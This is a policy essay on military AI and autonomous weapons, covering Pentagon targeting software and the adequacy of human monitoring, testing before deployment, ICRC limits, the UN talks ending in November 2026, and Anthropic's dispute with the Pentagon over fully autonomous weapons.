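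The same doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. Under the doctrine, forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for what happens whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Even if that is true today, it doesn't settle how the doctrine might be applied later.

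The doctrine doesn't settle how much monitoring is enough. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry. One officer monitoring them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. The army would need 17 officers monitoring at the same time to give each decision a minute.

More automation might still prevent some errors. Bloomberg reports that some targeting experts hope software will compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, could be an example of the kind of error they hope to catch. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. As long as nobody treats the absence of a flag as clearance to strike, this kind of check needs much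 less proof than a weapon, because a false alarm takes up at most a few minutes of an analyst's time.

### Independent tests before use

In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, a former director of the operational testing office, writes that testers face a dilemma because software may change every month. Those who want testing before use think such frequent change is a reason to test faster. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* compares the present situation to fielding a fighter jet that has never had a flight test, which no military would do.

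Owen Daniels, a researcher associated with CSET, wants testers to try AI in battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, assumes that future forces will often fight with poor communications or none. Headquarters then can't correct a system mid-mission, so its users have to know beforehand where it fails. He wants them to have "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt", and calls for faster feedback between troops and industry. Companies that sell AI to the military helped fund the report and would benefit from greater confidence in their products, but the harsher tests it recommends would not make their work easier.

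Kane and Chaudhry go further and argue that testing speeds up adoption, because commanders field only what has passed a test they trust and operators bypass tools whose failures nobody has identified. If so, a 30-day deadline that leaves too little time for evaluation would slow the adoption it is meant to speed up. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) by a former Army aviation officer takes a similar view. It favours small firms, rapid experiments and quickly discarding failures, but warns that severe cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption and endanger soldiers.

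The claim about adoption is plausible, but nobody has shown it with data, and the Pentagon is a counterexample. People there evidently took up AI without waiting for independent testers to map the models' failures. Perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before it opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models. By September 2026 up to 2 million did so each week, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

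Defenders of testing can reply that drafting a memo differs from approving a strike, and that heavy use doesn't show that people trust a system only as much as its reliability warrants. Horowitz thinks commanders who trust their screens too much are a greater danger than killer drones. Kane and Chaudhry worry about both excessive trust and excessive distrust. Both could occur if people trust a fluent system at first and abandon it after a visible failure. But the two worries lead to different predictions about the first few months of use, which the Pentagon could check against its own logs.

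The more practical objection is that testing takes too long. Kane and Chaudhry respond by separating two procedures that people often confuse. Security accreditation establishes whether software endangers the network it runs on, and a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. Capability evaluation establishes whether the software does what its seller claims, under which conditions it does so, and how it fails. They would make provisional accreditation normal but let nobody relax the requirement for capability evaluation before use. They write that a model that has never shown its accuracy against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell".

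That comparison need not take long. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, while human analysts did so 84 per cent of the time. If the software and the analysts each labelled 100 independent images with those results, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 12 to 36 percentage points. A test of this size would reveal a large gap within days, but it would do almost nothing to rule out a rare disaster, which would take thousands of tests under the trial formula. A call for "testing first" therefore doesn't specify whether the army must show how the software compares with analysts or rule out a rare disaster.

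### Limits that reduce the need for trust

The International Committee of the Red Cross asks instead whether a commander can foresee every strike a weapon might make. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target, time or place of a strike. The weapon strikes whatever matches a general profile, such as a vehicle's shape or heat. The law of war still requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, so the commander must judge every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes such as a bus turning onto the road.

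According to the ICRC, a commander can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. It proposes limits on:

- the types of target;
- the duration, the area and the scale of an operation;
- the situation, so that no civilians or civilian objects are present.

It also calls for effective supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. It would ban any autonomous weapon that people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and any that targets people directly.

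The loitering munition example shows how much effect such limits can have. Suppose the munition searches countryside with 10 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its recogniser labels each of them as a military truck with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label among n vehicles is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The second error rate in the table is the invented figure for snow-covered buses after the winter retraining.

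| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Chance of a wrong label if f is 1 in 1,000 | If f is 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres | 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 4 square kilometres | 40 | 4% | 55% |
| A zone without civilians | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Shrinking the area helps as much as making the recogniser 25 times better, and engineers can enforce the boundary with hand-written code that retraining doesn't change. But a bad update to the recogniser can still undo the benefit. The limit on situations, which confines use to a zone without civilians, is the strongest of the three because it alone protects civilians whatever the error rate. It doesn't protect friendly troops, who may drive similar trucks.

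Armies already work this way more than the public debate suggests. The ICRC notes that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and that an operator can nearly always intervene. These targets are military by nature, but a farmhouse becomes a military objective only when soldiers use it. A weapon that relies on a general target profile is badly suited to detecting that they have left.

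The limits would rule out much of what armies hope to gain from learned recognisers, since enemies often fight in towns and hide among civilians. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz adds a historical objection. About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s, and no human supervises a radar-seeking missile after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on top of a hospital. He thinks such weapons are far better for civilians than the area bombing of the Second World War. A rule against machines that select targets might unintentionally prohibit these weapons too.

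The ICRC's definition resolves part of this, because it excludes drones that lock onto a target a person has already picked. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the Bumblebee drone in Ukraine completes an attack by itself once a human has selected the target. The comparison with area bombing is also less useful than one with the weapons a commander could use today, some of which are precise and leave the choice of target to a person.

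The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC has in mind, among other things, machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. A recogniser that engineers retrain between missions doesn't do that, but each new version would still have to be "sufficiently" predictable, and a lawyer would need test results to judge that. The limits therefore reduce the amount of proof an army needs, but it still needs some.

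### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but did not win consensus.

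The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible text, so the decision is more than an agreement to keep talking. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty, and reminded governments that 163 states had backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument.

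Any single party can still block the result in 2028. Some observers therefore want states to prepare for a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Speaking in April to Common Dreams for *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which other states concluded over the objections of some major powers. Such a treaty wouldn't bind the armies that stay out, probably including those furthest ahead with autonomous weapons. Ukraine, despite being at war, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

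### No lethal decisions yet

Anthropic opposes fully autonomous weapons for now because it considers today's AI too unreliable, but it doesn't object to them in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that partially autonomous weapons are vital to the defence of democracy and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he said that frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't exercise the critical judgement that trained troops do, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

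He had some outside support. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety specialist quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, argued from published evaluations that four commercial models the Pentagon had turned to would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical military uses. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI also said that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. According to Transformer, OpenAI relies on keeping its models in data centres to prevent this, since a weapon that has to decide without a radio link needs the model on board. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon while the link works.

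The Pentagon's answer was mainly about authority. It wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports. The dispute led the department to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Michael had a point, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive, but who has the authority to decide doesn't affect how reliable the models are. Kane and Chaudhry also see problems in leaving such policy to private firms, though they think the Pentagon weakens its claim to be the sole judge when it lacks the staff to check what suppliers deliver.

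A better objection is that a claim of "not reliable enough" should specify the task and the standard. Amodei's statement gives no error rate and treats all fully autonomous weapons alike. It also concerns general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a small vehicle recogniser. Newer models have also appeared since February. His best reply would be that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the weapon. A supplier that knows of no adequate test has reason to refuse, even if it can't say exactly how often its model would fail.

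### No lethal decisions ever

Many campaigners would object to autonomous weapons even if the model never failed. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) argued that the deeper problem is letting sensors and software replace human decisions about who lives and who dies.

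The argument is that killing a person is permissible, if ever, only when somebody has judged that this person may be killed in these circumstances. A machine that matches heat and shape to a profile makes no such judgement, so the person it kills dies without anyone having made one, even if a careful officer would have reached the same decision.

The first step is the weak one, because a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it, and most people who accept war accept artillery. If an autonomous weapon also killed fewer civilians than the gunner, requiring a human decision would mean more civilian deaths, and the people killed might not have cared who decided. Campaigners can answer that somebody at least chose that trench at that hour, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither the target nor the time. They can also argue that a weapon can be accurate without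 being autonomous, since a person can pick the target and leave only the guidance to the machine. This second answer is strong when there is a radio link and time to use it, and weaker when an enemy jams the link.

Precedent suggests that accuracy doesn't always decide whether states accept a weapon. States banned blinding lasers in the 1990s, before armies had widely used them, although a laser can be a very precise weapon. The UN human rights office is also concerned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove that risk, and better recognisers would make such weapons more useful to these groups.

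### Where the disagreement is about facts

The dispute depends partly on whether tests predict behaviour in combat. If they do, an army that skips them gives up information it could easily have had. If they don't, the case is stronger for Hegseth's experiments in the field and for the ICRC's limits, which rely less on test scores. The Pentagon could check whether the object types on which Maven did worst in the 18th Airborne Corps' evaluations also produced the most errors in Iran, but it would need a record of errors, which Kane and Chaudhry say doesn't exist.

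People also disagree about whether systems can be both updated quickly and vetted seriously. A three-week check fits into Hegseth's 30 days, but if a check takes four months and the supplier releases a model every three, the next model arrives before the check is finished. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) observes that NSPM-11 rests on the assumption that speed and safety can be pursued in parallel. Kane and Chaudhry's doubts about the Pentagon's capacity, and GAO's findings on vacancies, suggest that the Pentagon doesn't yet have the staff to do both.

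The April doctrine's "human monitoring" depends on how many errors operators catch. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10 per cent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes aspects of this account. On those figures, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and reviewing all 37,000 would have taken 206 hours, or about five weeks of work for one person. Reviewers would have had to catch 90 per cent of the errors, at 20 seconds per decision, to bring the number of people listed by mistake below 400. An army that knew what share of errors its reviewers caught at that speed could judge whether their approval was an effective safeguard.

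Tests cannot show whether a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier should decide to kill a person. They can estimate how many lives would be lost by refusing to use such machines, but people who agree on that estimate may still disagree on whether to refuse. Anthropic and the campaigners are unreliable allies for the same reason. If the models became reliable and somebody built the guardrails, Amodei's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons would no longer apply, but Stop Killer Robots would still want to ban the ones that target people.
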